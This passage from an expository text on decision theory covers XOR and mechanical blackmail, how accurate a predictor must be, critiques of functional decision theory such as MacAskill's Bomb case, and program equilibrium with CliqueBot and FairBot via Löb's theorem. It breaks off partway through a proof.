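CDT and EDT agents both pay in mechanical blackmail. They come apart in XOR blackmail, which takes its name from the logical operation "exactly one of the two". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He also predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to ask for it. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

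- The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule. If the predictor makes no mistakes, there are four possible outcomes:

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| **She would pay** | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| **She would refuse** | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

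An EDT agent who has received the letter reasons that if she pays, the house must be free of termites and she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, it must have them and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays. A CDT agent refuses because paying will not get rid of any termites. An FDT agent refuses because her decision affects when the letter comes but not whether the house has termites. As the table shows, a policy of paying costs her $1,000 if the house is sound and gains her nothing if it is infested. *Cheating Death in Damascus* counts the $1,000 loss in both cases, although an agent who pays would get no letter if there were termites. Correcting this does not change which policy is better.

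The CDT and FDT agents would still disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose that each has termites and has just refused to pay. The CDT agent will say that she would have had the same letter and the same termites, but $1,000 less. Her answer requires imagining that an infallible predictor made a mistake. The FDT agent will say that the letter would never have come.

In Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version, the bad news is a company scandal that would cost the agent $150 million and has a 0.4 per cent chance of being real. The predictor asks for $100 million. An agent who would pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, so she loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for an agent who would refuse.

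EDT's defenders often reply to such cases that an agent who knows her own mind well enough will stop treating her act as evidence. This reply does not help here, because an EDT agent pays even if she already knows that she will. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think the case supports David Lewis's charge that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". They do not think Newcomb's problem supports it, because FDT agents also take one box, and they do not manage the news. They prefer their own example, which needs no exotic predictor. A prisoner whose captors may torture him sees a red light, which is a bad sign. Under EDT, he should pay $1 to rig the light so that red means less. But the example involves memory loss, and the verdict depends on a disputed view of what he should believe afterwards.

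Despite its name, XOR blackmail is not extortion. The predictor does not threaten to do anything, and his decision does not affect whether there are termites. Refusing is safe even if he is a poor predictor, because paying him never helps. In mechanical blackmail, however, refusing can cost the agent $1,000,000 if the blackmailer makes a mistake.

### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

Suppose that the mechanical blackmailer predicts correctly with probability *p*, both when his victim would pay and when she would refuse. An agent who would pay receives a threat with probability *p*, so her expected loss is $1,000*p*. An agent who would refuse receives a threat only by mistake, with probability 1 − *p*, so her expected loss is $1,000,000(1 − *p*).

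| Accuracy | Expected cost of a policy of paying | Expected cost of a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900 | $100,000 |
| 99% | $990 | $10,000 |
| 99.9% | $999 | $1,000 |
| 99.99% | $999.90 | $100 |

Refusing to pay is better only if the blackmailer is right slightly more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An FDT agent pays a blackmailer who is right 99 per cent of the time, which is the accuracy of Newcomb's predictor.

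Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this limit. In their version, the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and sometimes mistakenly threatens someone who would not. If he makes this mistake 0.09 per cent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. She refuses even when she knows he sent her letter by mistake, and then she loses $1,000,000. They say she pays if the error rate is 0.011 per cent, but this must be a misprint for 0.11 per cent, since refusing would cost only $110 on average at the lower rate.

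The threshold is so high because the demand is small compared with the harm. For a demand *D* and a harm *H*, refusing is better when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *D*). In the stock market example, where the researcher demands $100 million and threatens a loss of $150 million, refusing is better when accuracy is above 60 per cent. The same formula gives the most a blackmailer can demand. If he is right 99 per cent of the time and threatens a loss of $1,000,000, an FDT agent will pay up to about $10,100, while a CDT agent will pay anything less than $1,000,000. FDT therefore limits how much an imperfect predictor can extort but does not prevent extortion entirely.

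### Blackmailers who threaten everyone

Whether refusing is better than paying depends on whether blackmailers act on their predictions, as well as on how accurate those predictions are. Suppose that every blackmailer predicts perfectly, but a share *u* of them ignore their predictions and threaten everyone. An agent who would pay always receives a threat and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse receives one only from the indiscriminate blackmailers, so she loses $1,000,000*u* on average. Refusing is better only if *u* is below 0.1 per cent. If one blackmailer in a hundred is indiscriminate, refusing costs $10,000 on average, ten times as much as paying.

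The two kinds of risk add up. An FDT agent would refuse to pay if the blackmailers were right 99.95 per cent of the time and none were indiscriminate, or if they were infallible and 0.06 per cent were indiscriminate. But if both problems were present at these rates, refusing would cost her about $1,100 on average, and she should pay.

She can do better if she can tell the blackmailers apart. Her policy can be to pay a blackmailer who has sent the same form letter to every house in the street and refuse anyone who has studied her first. But she has to distinguish them by something she can see about the blackmailer himself. If she reasoned that only an indiscriminate blackmailer would write to someone who always refuses, and so she may as well pay him, the others would foresee this and write to her too.

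FDT therefore supports "never give in to threats" only against blackmailers who predict very well and act on their predictions. A contributor to *iran and fdt*, a discussion on LessWrong, asks people to stop attributing the slogan to the theory. The contributor argues that FDT recommends refusing only "sufficiently good simulators" whose behaviour depends on simulating you, which almost never describes a real threat, and says the absolute rule comes from a fictional society in the story *planecrash*. How often real threats meet the conditions is an empirical question that the blackmail problems do not answer, but the thresholds show how demanding the conditions are when the harm is a thousand times the demand.

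### Threats and offers

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker also wants $1,000, and he also acts only if he expects the agent to pay. An FDT agent pays him but refuses a perfect blackmailer. She does not need a special rule about threats to do this, because the same comparison gives different answers. If both men predict perfectly, these are her losses:

| | If he expects her to pay | If he expects her to refuse |
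|---|---|---|
| **Driver** | He rescues her; she loses $1,000 | He leaves her in the desert; she loses $1,000,000 |
| **Blackmailer** | He threatens her; she loses $1,000 | He leaves her alone; she loses nothing |

The driver finds the agent already in danger and will rescue her if he expects her to pay, whereas the blackmailer puts her in danger because he expects her to pay. She therefore wants the driver to expect payment and the blackmailer to expect refusal, and she can bring this about only by being an agent who would pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer. On this account, a proposal is an offer if you do better when the person making it expects you to agree, and a threat if you do better when he expects you to refuse.

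Once the driver has reached the city, or the blackmailer has started his program, the distinction is harder to see. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, another LessWrong discussion, asks how an agent could tell a threat from a trade by looking only at the payoffs. By that measure, not blowing up your car might count as a charitable gift. The agent needs some way to tell them apart so that she can refuse threats and still cooperate in trade. The discussion suggests that "blackmail" may be our name for cases in which we have already concluded that we should not cooperate, rather than a simple property of the situation.

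FDT fits this suggestion quite well. The agent first works out which policy is better and can apply the label afterwards. But to work that out, she has to know what the other person would have done if he had expected her to refuse, and she may not be able to tell that from the demand. A stranger who asks for $1,000 to switch off a dangerous machine could be a mechanic who found it running or the person who started it.

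The distinction also depends on how accurately the driver and the blackmailer predict the agent. An FDT agent pays the driver if he is right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time, because being believed is worth $1,000,000 to her and paying costs only $1,000. She refuses the blackmailer only if he is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Between those figures she pays both, even though only the driver is helping her.

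### Blackmailers who choose not to look

So far the blackmailer's rule has been a fixed part of the problem. But a blackmailer can choose his rule, and he may choose a different one if his victims refuse to pay.

Suppose the blackmailer stops making predictions and starts his program against everyone. An FDT agent's decision no longer affects whether she receives a letter, so she compares paying $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 and pays. He profits by ignoring her policy, and he could also profit by predicting less accurately. A perfect predictor gets nothing from an FDT agent, but one who is known to be right only 99 per cent of the time gets $990 on average. If she treats his methods as given, he has a reason to predict badly or not at all.

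A defender of FDT can answer that she should not treat them as given. If he stopped looking because he expected her to pay blackmailers who don't look, then his decision to stop also depended on her decision function. If her policy had been to refuse him anyway, he would have had no reason to stop. On this view, she should ask whether he would have been indiscriminate whatever she was going to do, perhaps because he is spiteful or incompetent. The threshold is again 0.1 per cent, but *u* is now the share of blackmailers who would have been indiscriminate in any case. She may have no way to estimate *u*, because a letter from someone who deliberately stopped looking can look exactly like a letter from someone who was never going to look.

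The fixed model also leaves out what it costs the blackmailer to carry out his threat. In mechanical blackmail, he gains $1,000 from each victim who pays and loses $1,000,000 over each one who refuses. A blackmailer who threatens people indiscriminately therefore loses money if even one victim in a thousand refuses, which is a good reason to expect few indiscriminate blackmailers of this kind. But if carrying out the threat costs him only $10, he profits as long as about one victim in a hundred pays. One agent's refusal then does little to discourage him unless many other people's decisions depend on the same function as hers.

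A further difficulty arises if the blackmailer and his target each choose a policy by predicting the other's. FDT's formula requires a graph of what depends on what, and each of them would prefer a graph in which the other adjusts.

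## The case for judging acts and relying on commitments

Most of FDT's critics accept that someone who would refuse a blackmailer fares better than someone who would pay, at least if the blackmailer predicts well. They think this gives the victim of mechanical blackmail good reason to become someone who refuses, but that if a letter comes anyway, refusing is still irrational.

### Rational dispositions and rational acts

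The philosopher William MacAskill defends this combination in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that one can judge anything by its expected effects, including acts, rules and characters, and he calls the causal version of this idea global CDT. The right act is the available act with the best expected effects, and the right disposition is the one it would be best to have. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can then be the right act, even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. MacAskill sees no contradiction in this, because one verdict is about an act and the other is about what sort of person to be.

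MacAskill compares this to chess. The winner is whoever checkmates the other king, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. It would be better to follow rules such as keeping the queen back early in the game. Likewise, a standard for judging acts may be a poor method for choosing them. MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are looking for the best method. Causal and evidential decision theorists are proposing standards for acts, so he finds it odd to treat functional decision theory as a rival to their theories.

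A causal decision theorist can explain much cooperation this way. Suppose Bill and Rose trade caps repeatedly, with the payoffs used earlier, and after each trade they have a probability *q* of meeting again. Each will stop trading for good if the other keeps a cap. Cooperating every time is worth 2/(1 − *q*), while keeping a cap is worth 3 once, so both should cooperate if *q* is above one third. Neither has to think about predictions or shared decision functions.

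Reputation does less to protect people from severe threats. Suppose refusing one blackmailer costs $1,000,000 but deters all the others, while paying costs $1,000 each time. Refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 1,000 later demands. Someone who expects fewer needs a firmer commitment, such as a contract that penalises her for paying.

People can also resist threats because of what they care about. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes Twinky, who has been arrested with her clone. They get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, Twinky's silence leads to two years in total and her confession to ten. If the clone confesses, the total is ten whatever Twinky does. Silence is never worse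 and may be better, so even a CDT agent will choose it. In the same way, a man with enough pride would rather be ruined with his blackmailer than pay, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone.

Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. One reader objected that this design blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategy for reaching them. Another drawback is that a proud victim refuses to pay even a blackmailer who threatens everyone, while an FDT agent would pay him and lose much less.

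### Bomb

MacAskill's main example against FDT is called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to find out which box she would take. He put a bomb in Left if he predicted that she would take Right, and otherwise left it empty. He makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, he told her that he had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her again, so she has no reputation to protect.

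CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 to take Right, while an FDT agent takes Left despite seeing the bomb there. Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000, as in Death in Damascus. If her policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb there, the predictor almost always foresees this and leaves the box empty, so her expected loss is $1,000,000 divided by a trillion trillion. If her policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb, she will almost always see one and pay the $100.

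| | Expected loss before the prediction | Loss once the bomb is in Left |
|---|---|---|
| **Take Left** | A millionth of a trillionth of a dollar | $1,000,000 |
| **Take Right** | $100 | $100 |

Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse for her than losing $100 a trillion trillion times over.

MacAskill thinks this advice violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle that he believes any plausible theory should respect. Under this principle, if you know exactly what situation you are in and what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. Expected utility is a tool for dealing with uncertainty, which is absent in this case. One might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything, but MacAskill replies that people are certain of whatever counts as their evidence, and that a principle about near certainty would serve him just as well.

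Beyond Bomb, Guaranteed Payoffs implies that Parfit's hitchhiker should not pay once she is in the city, and that the victim of mechanical blackmail should pay once the letter has come. It does not apply to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma or the ordinary Newcomb problem, because there the agent does not know what the twin has done or what is in the box. It is therefore an objection to being updateless, but not to logical dependence. An agent following a version of FDT that updated on observations would take Right in Bomb and still cooperate with a twin. But it would also pay the blackmailer, so a defender who adopts this version loses the resistance to threats that made FDT attractive.

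A commenter on MacAskill's post asks what the simulated agent saw. FDT recommends taking Left and burning only if the simulation also saw a bomb. If the predictor showed it an empty Left box, FDT recommends the same choice as MacAskill, which is to take Right and pay $100 when Left holds a bomb. The agent can adopt the policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The predictor will then foresee that she takes the empty box and will almost always leave it empty.

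In that case, the agent cannot tell by looking whether she is the real person or the simulation. Some defenders of FDT take this as a reason to choose Left, since a simulation that chooses Left saves the real person $100. The same comment observes that a selfish agent would still choose Right, because if she is the simulation, her choice does not affect her own welfare, and if she is real, Left will kill her. Choosing Left makes sense only if she cares about the real person even when she might not be that person. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, makes a similar objection and adds that we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, in which case anyone who is conscious knows that she is real.

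### Judging by the odds beforehand

Abram Demski, who considers himself a defender of FDT, replied to MacAskill that FDT is meant to maximise expected utility according to the problem's initial probabilities. By that measure, Left does better than Right in all but one case in a trillion trillion. He compares the unlucky agent to a gambler who loses a bet at those odds and then complains that making the bet was irrational.

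The agent in Bomb can still take Right, while the gambler cannot take back his stake after the dice have landed. The comparison omits this difference, which matters to the critics. A gambler who could withdraw after losing would do so, but a defender of FDT can answer that nobody who foresaw this would have accepted his bet.

Demski also argues that a decision problem should specify how agents get into it. The predictor's error rate is part of this, and it implies that people who would take Left hardly ever see a bomb. If someone had put a bomb in the Left box without predicting anything, FDT would recommend Right. CDT and EDT agents treat the two cases alike because they care only about what is in the boxes now.

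MacAskill worries that judging by earlier probabilities would make people ignore what they learn, for example that they now prefer hummus sandwiches to avocado ones. But an updateless agent still uses what she learns, as Dai's urn example showed. Demski similarly replies that the agent's best policy is to choose whichever filling she turns out to like.

Defenders also point out how unlikely the situation is. If the predictor were perfect, someone who would take Left could never see a bomb there, so the scenario would contradict itself. But FDT also recommends Left when the predictor is much less reliable. If the agent values her life at $1,000,000, Left is the better policy whenever the predictor errs in fewer than about one in 10,000 cases. If a million people followed FDT and the predictor erred once in 100,000 cases, about ten would knowingly burn to death and the others would save $100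 each. The predictor in MacAskill's version errs far less often, so fewer people would die, but FDT's advice to anyone who sees the bomb is just as hard to accept.

In a case from Bentham's Bulldog, defenders of FDT cannot appeal to rarity. Everyone in the world is asleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9 per cent of the time wakes only those who, he predicts, will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. Nearly all FDT agents wake up, and nearly all of them cut off a leg thirty years later. This seems crazy to Bentham's Bulldog, because by then they are already awake.

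The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with the leg in place of the $1,000. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay cannot object to cutting off the leg merely on the ground that the benefit has already arrived. She could say that the hitchhiker made a promise and owes the driver something, which would explain why paying him seems reasonable and mutilating oneself does not. But that is a moral reason, and FDT is supposed to recommend paying even when the hitchhiker cares only about herself.

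### Where FDT agents do worse

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts extremely well but not perfectly, and you know that you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. You would probably have avoided the threat if you had been someone who refuses, but you can no longer choose to avoid it. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

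A reader replied that FDT also recommends paying if the demand is small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. If ruin would cost you $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing the $1 demand only if he errs less than about once in a million cases. Schwarz answered that FDT still recommends refusing at some level of reliability short of perfection, which is all his example requires.

A defender of FDT can at least say that people who refuse blackmail usually avoid it. Schwarz tried to rule out this kind of defense with a case he calls Procreation. A woman is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. She would rather exist miserably than not exist at all.

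Suppose she values a childless life at 100, a life with children at 80 and never existing at 0. A CDT agent stays childless and gets 100, since her decision cannot undo her birth. An FDT agent considers what would happen if FDT recommended against having children. With some probability *q*, her father would have followed the same advice and she would never have been born. By her calculation, staying childless is therefore worth 100(1 − *q*). If *q* is above 20 per cent, this is less than 80, so she has children and gets 80.

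Some readers said the story was incoherent because the father's choice matches hers only if his existence also depended on his own father's choice, and so on back through every generation. Schwarz replied that she needs only some reason to believe that her father faced the same choice. That seems enough to make the story possible, although weaker evidence would lower *q*, and when *q* is below 20 per cent, FDT agrees with CDT.

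Another reader suggested a case about money, and Schwarz filled in the details. Alice gave Fred $20 on Monday, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that she read about FDT on Monday and gave him $20 because it amused her that the theory would tell him to return $9. If FDT had told him to keep the money, she would have given him only $10. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9, because he would end up with $11 rather than $10, whereas if he follows CDT, he keeps all $20. Since Alice studied the theory and not Fred, he would have received the $20 whichever theory he followed.

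Yudkowsky and Soares could call this game unfair, because Fred's payoff depends on what FDT recommends as well as on what he does. They could also say that a CDT agent does well here only because of other people's views about FDT. The woman in Procreation similarly owes her life to a father who followed FDT. But both cases are still a problem for anyone who defends FDT as a theory of good dispositions. An engineer would design Fred to keep the money, since Alice never examines him. FDT recommends returning it, because FDT counts everything that depends on its recommendation, including decisions that Fred's own disposition could not affect.

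### What counts as doing better

Both sides claim that their agents do better, and both can be right about the same figures. Take a mechanical blackmailer who is right 99.99 per cent of the time, and let him consider 10,000 people who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse. On average, these are the results:

| | Number threatened | Average loss per person | Average loss per person threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
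| **Would pay** | 9,999 | $999.90 | $1,000 |
| **Would refuse** | 1 | $100 | $1,000,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares count everyone when they compare decision theories, including people who never face the decision in question. Schwarz would rather compare the theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, but concedes that he cannot prove it is the right test.

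MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat several tests as if they were one: how much utility an agent gets over her life, how much she would average if she faced the same dilemma repeatedly, and how she would do in situations other than her own. The result of the lifetime test depends on what the world is like. For example, if other people burned followers of FDT at the stake, no parent would want a child to follow it.

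Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the same complaint about the literature generally and proposes a definite measure, the average utility people would have if a policy-maker could get a whole population to follow a given decision theory, perhaps through education. He writes the problem as a system of equations in which each variable depends on its causes, and includes the agent's decision theory as one of the variables. An intervention can then change the theory without changing anything that does not depend on it.

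In Newcomb's problem, let *x* be the small sum, *z* the large sum, and Δ the amount by which switching the population from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. CDT agents gain *x* from the extra box but lose *z*Δ because the predictor fills fewer boxes, so CDT does better if Δ is less than *x*/*z*, which is 0.1 per cent with the usual sums. If the predictor looks only at people's age, sex and education, and these stay the same, Δ is zero and CDT does better. If Δ is more than 0.1 per cent, a theory that recommends taking one box does better. That includes FDT when it recommends one box, because under Sjölander's assumptions all theories that lead everyone to the same act do equally well.

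This turns a vague claim into one that evidence could settle. But a causal decision theorist can accept the result either way, because it concerns the effects of making people follow a theory. Global CDT already allows that one-boxing may be a good disposition to spread and still be the wrong act for each person facing the boxes.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT by asking how someone could build Newcomb's problem. He works through cases in which the participant knows more or less about how the prediction is made. With present-day methods, a predictor could sort people into categories, such as graduates with high blood pressure, and predict that each person will do what most people in that category have done. Even if the predictor is only 90 per cent accurate, an EDT agent values one box at $900,000 and both at $101,000. Neal argues that in such a case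 it is rational to take both.

He also shows that added details can easily turn Newcomb's problem into a different problem. In a story he takes from Viger, Hefer and Viger, a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked her only whether she studied philosophy, and she has just heard her classmates scoff at someone for taking one box. She can infer that the predictor expected her to take both and left the opaque box empty. This is effectively the same as seeing inside the box, so EDT also recommends taking both.

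Neal thinks a predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts to predict her choice almost perfectly. If the simulation is conscious, a person deliberating cannot tell whether she is the simulation, whose choice causally determines whether the predictor fills the box. Suppose she thinks the chances are even and wants the real participant to be rich. Taking one box then gains $500,000 on average and costs $500 on average, so CDT recommends it. The argument relies on the same concern for the real person that the critics questioned in Bomb.

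Neal's realistic cases are more of a problem for EDT than for FDT. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor does not run anything like the agent's decision procedure, so on the most natural reading FDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, since the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski replies that it is not clear one should take one box against such a crude predictor. If both are right about what FDT recommends, it disagrees with CDT less often than the usual version of Newcomb's problem suggests.

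### When CDT recommends its own replacement

Demski uses the argument from precommitment against the critics. He argues that CDT and EDT agents who could choose how to make later decisions would pick FDT for many of the problems that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, while FDT agents would keep FDT. A critic who says that people should become the sort who refuse threats seems to recommend that they stop following CDT.

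But a CDT agent would not adopt FDT in full. As in retro blackmail, she sees no benefit in changing how she responds to someone who has already studied her. If the predictor has already made his prediction, for example, she would pay nothing to become someone who takes the bomb. She would choose to become an agent who follows FDT when dealing with future predictions and CDT when dealing with past ones.

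Critics who deny that a good decision theory must recommend its own use can point to ethics. MacAskill notes that some people would do less good if they believed in utilitarianism, which does not show that utilitarianism is false. This position is consistent, but it leads to awkward advice about blackmail. A disposition to refuse deters a blackmailer only if the agent will actually refuse when threatened, so the critic has to tell her to acquire the disposition and also tell her that she is making a mistake whenever she acts on it.

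Philosophers had debated whether "resolute" choice, which means sticking to a plan against one's present preferences, has to be a mistake. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys the arguments that a rational person can choose this way. Some philosophers argue that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. Others judge ways of deliberating instead of acts, and conclude that it is rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it goes against what one now prefers. FDT's defenders need something like the second argument to show that an act is rational because it comes from a good disposition.

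Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, tries to do without it. He proposes cooperating with one's past self on the basis of a single general commitment, made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. From a causal point of view, this gives the same recommendations as FDT only for predictions that the commitment can influence. The predictor in Bomb died long ago, so a commitment made today will not change what he put in the box.

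A reader of Schmied's post thought the argument could stop there, since the best algorithm to choose need not produce the rational act, much as the best moral rules may sometimes forbid the act with the best results. Schmied disagreed, replying that FDT's defenders make the stranger claim that the act which looks irrational in the moment is the correct one. He thinks they are right, and he offers the language of commitment for people who find that claim absurd, not as his own final position.

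The two sides disagree about when to evaluate a choice and about what the agent should regard as depending on it. In Bomb and mechanical blackmail, the timing is decisive, because the agent takes the bomb or refuses to pay only if she uses the probabilities that held before she saw the bomb or the letter. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent has no such observation to set aside, and the issue is whether to treat the twin's choice as depending on her own. Procreation involves both disagreements, because the woman has to set aside the fact that she exists and treat her father's decision as if it depended on hers.

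## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

FDT's defenders and critics disagree about what a player should treat as depending on her choice. Players who submit programs can avoid much of this dispute by making cooperation conditional on something they can check, most simply whether the opponent's program is a copy of their own.

### Cooperating with exact copies

In 1984, Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, as did Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) reached the same idea from computer science, starting from John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

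CliqueBot needs access to its own text, but it cannot contain a full quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to contain another, and so on without end. Programmers solve this with quining, in which a program contains a template and instructions for inserting the template into itself. In Tennenholtz's version, the computer that runs both programs also lets them compare their files.

Hofstadter's superrational players assume that their opponents will reason as they do. CliqueBot does not need this assumption, because it can check whether the other program's code is identical to its own.

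### Program equilibrium and the folk theorem

Tennenholtz defines a program equilibrium as a choice of programs (*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ), one for each player, such that no player *i* can raise their expected payoff *U*ᵢ by replacing *p*ᵢ while the others keep their programs.

Two CliqueBots are an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but so are two programs that always defect. Letting players submit programs therefore makes cooperation possible but does not rule out mutual defection.

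Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs are possible in equilibrium. His result resembles the "folk theorems" that game theorists had proved for repeated games. It uses each player's threat point, which is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold her if she responds as well as she can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 0, because the worst an opponent can do is defect, and the best response is to defect too. The theorem states that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

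- The players can produce it by each choosing a move, or by each choosing at random with fixed probabilities.
- It gives every player at least her threat point.

Suppose Bill always hands over his blue cap and Rose tosses a coin to decide whether to hand over her red one. Bill averages 0.5 and Rose averages 2.5, so both do better than the 0 they would get if both kept their caps. They can each submit a program that compares the two programs' texts. If the texts match, the program hands over the cap when playing for Bill and tosses the coin when playing for Rose. If they differ, it keeps the cap. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other's program would then keep its cap and leave the player who switched with at most 0. No equilibrium can give a player less than 0, because that player could always submit a program that keeps the cap.

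With more than two players, the program also contains a separate punishment for each player who might deviate. Tennenholtz assumes that the players randomise independently. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Kalai and colleagues later proved a more general theorem that covers correlated play, such as when all players act on the same coin toss.

The theorem does not specify which equilibrium the players should choose. Equal exchange and Rose's coin toss both qualify, but if Bill submits a program for one and Rose submits a program for the other, the texts differ and neither player gets a cap.

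### Why copy-matching is brittle

CliqueBots can fail to cooperate even when their programmers want the same arrangement. If Bill puts an extra blank line in his program, it no longer matches Rose's, and both get 0. The same happens if they write in different programming languages. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for this reason. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

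Programmers could give each program a list of other program texts to accept. They would have to find every suitable program in advance and check that it would cooperate in return, so people would do all the reasoning outside the program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to interpret an opponent's code. This tolerates differences in wording, but the interpretation is approximate, so it does not guarantee that the opponent will cooperate.

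A program could also simulate its opponent to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever reaches a decision. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does what its opponent does against it. If the probability is 1 per cent, two such programs go through about a hundred rounds of simulation on average before one of them cooperates outright, and every earlier simulation then copies that move. However, a program that always defects will exploit Oesterheld's program 1 per cent of the time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* also shows that simulation-based programs cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem unless they share a source of randomness.

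Barasz and colleagues instead use formal proof, which lets a program establish what its opponent will do without running it.

### Proof, provability and Löb's theorem

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. The programs below look for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about the natural numbers. PA deals only with numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed how to assign a number to every formula and every proof, and the same can be done for programs. "This program cooperates with that one" then becomes a statement about numbers, which PA may be able to prove.

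The same coding lets PA express statements about its own proofs. For any statement φ, there is a statement about numbers that is true exactly when PA has a proof of φ. Logicians write this statement as □φ and call □ the provability operator. As Levine explains, □φ is a sentence within PA and can appear as a line in one of its proofs, whereas "PA ⊢ φ" is our claim, made from outside the system, that a proof of φ exists.

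We believe that whatever PA proves is true, so one might expect PA to prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for every φ. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does this only for statements it can already prove:

> If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ, and let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then φ". Assume that L is provable. A proof of L can be checked, so PA can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of φ, and φ itself then follows from □φ → φ. So if L is provable, then φ, which is L itself. PA can carry out every step of this reasoning, so PA proves L. PA can then also prove that L is provable, and together with L this gives φ.

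One consequence is that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ means that PA never proves 0 = 1. If PA could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1. This result, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, complicates the design of programs that must prove that another program will *not* cooperate.

### FairBot

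FairBot is the program that cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. If X(Y) is the move that program X makes on reading program Y, and C and D stand for cooperate and defect, the definition is:

> FairBot(X) = C if and only if PA ⊢ [X(FairBot) = C]

FairBot defects if no proof exists, which is an idealisation because a search through infinitely many possible proofs might never finish. Versions with a limit on proof length always finish.

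FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. Its play against itself is harder to work out. Each copy cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. Mutual cooperation would fit this rule, and mutual defection seems to fit it too.

Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate. Let φ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA has a proof of φ, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so φ is true. PA can establish this from FairBot's code, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ. Both copies therefore find a proof of φ and cooperate.

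This works because FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also study a program that cooperates *unless* it proves that its opponent defects. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot. If there is a proof that they defect, they defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

### Two FairBots written differently

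The short argument relies on both players using the same program. Suppose instead that Bill and Rose each write their own FairBot, in different programming languages. Let A be the statement "Bill's program cooperates with Rose's" and B the statement "Rose's program cooperates with Bill's". Barasz and colleagues prove that both are true as follows:

1. PA ⊢ □B → A, and PA ⊢ □A → B. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, and PA can verify this from the code.
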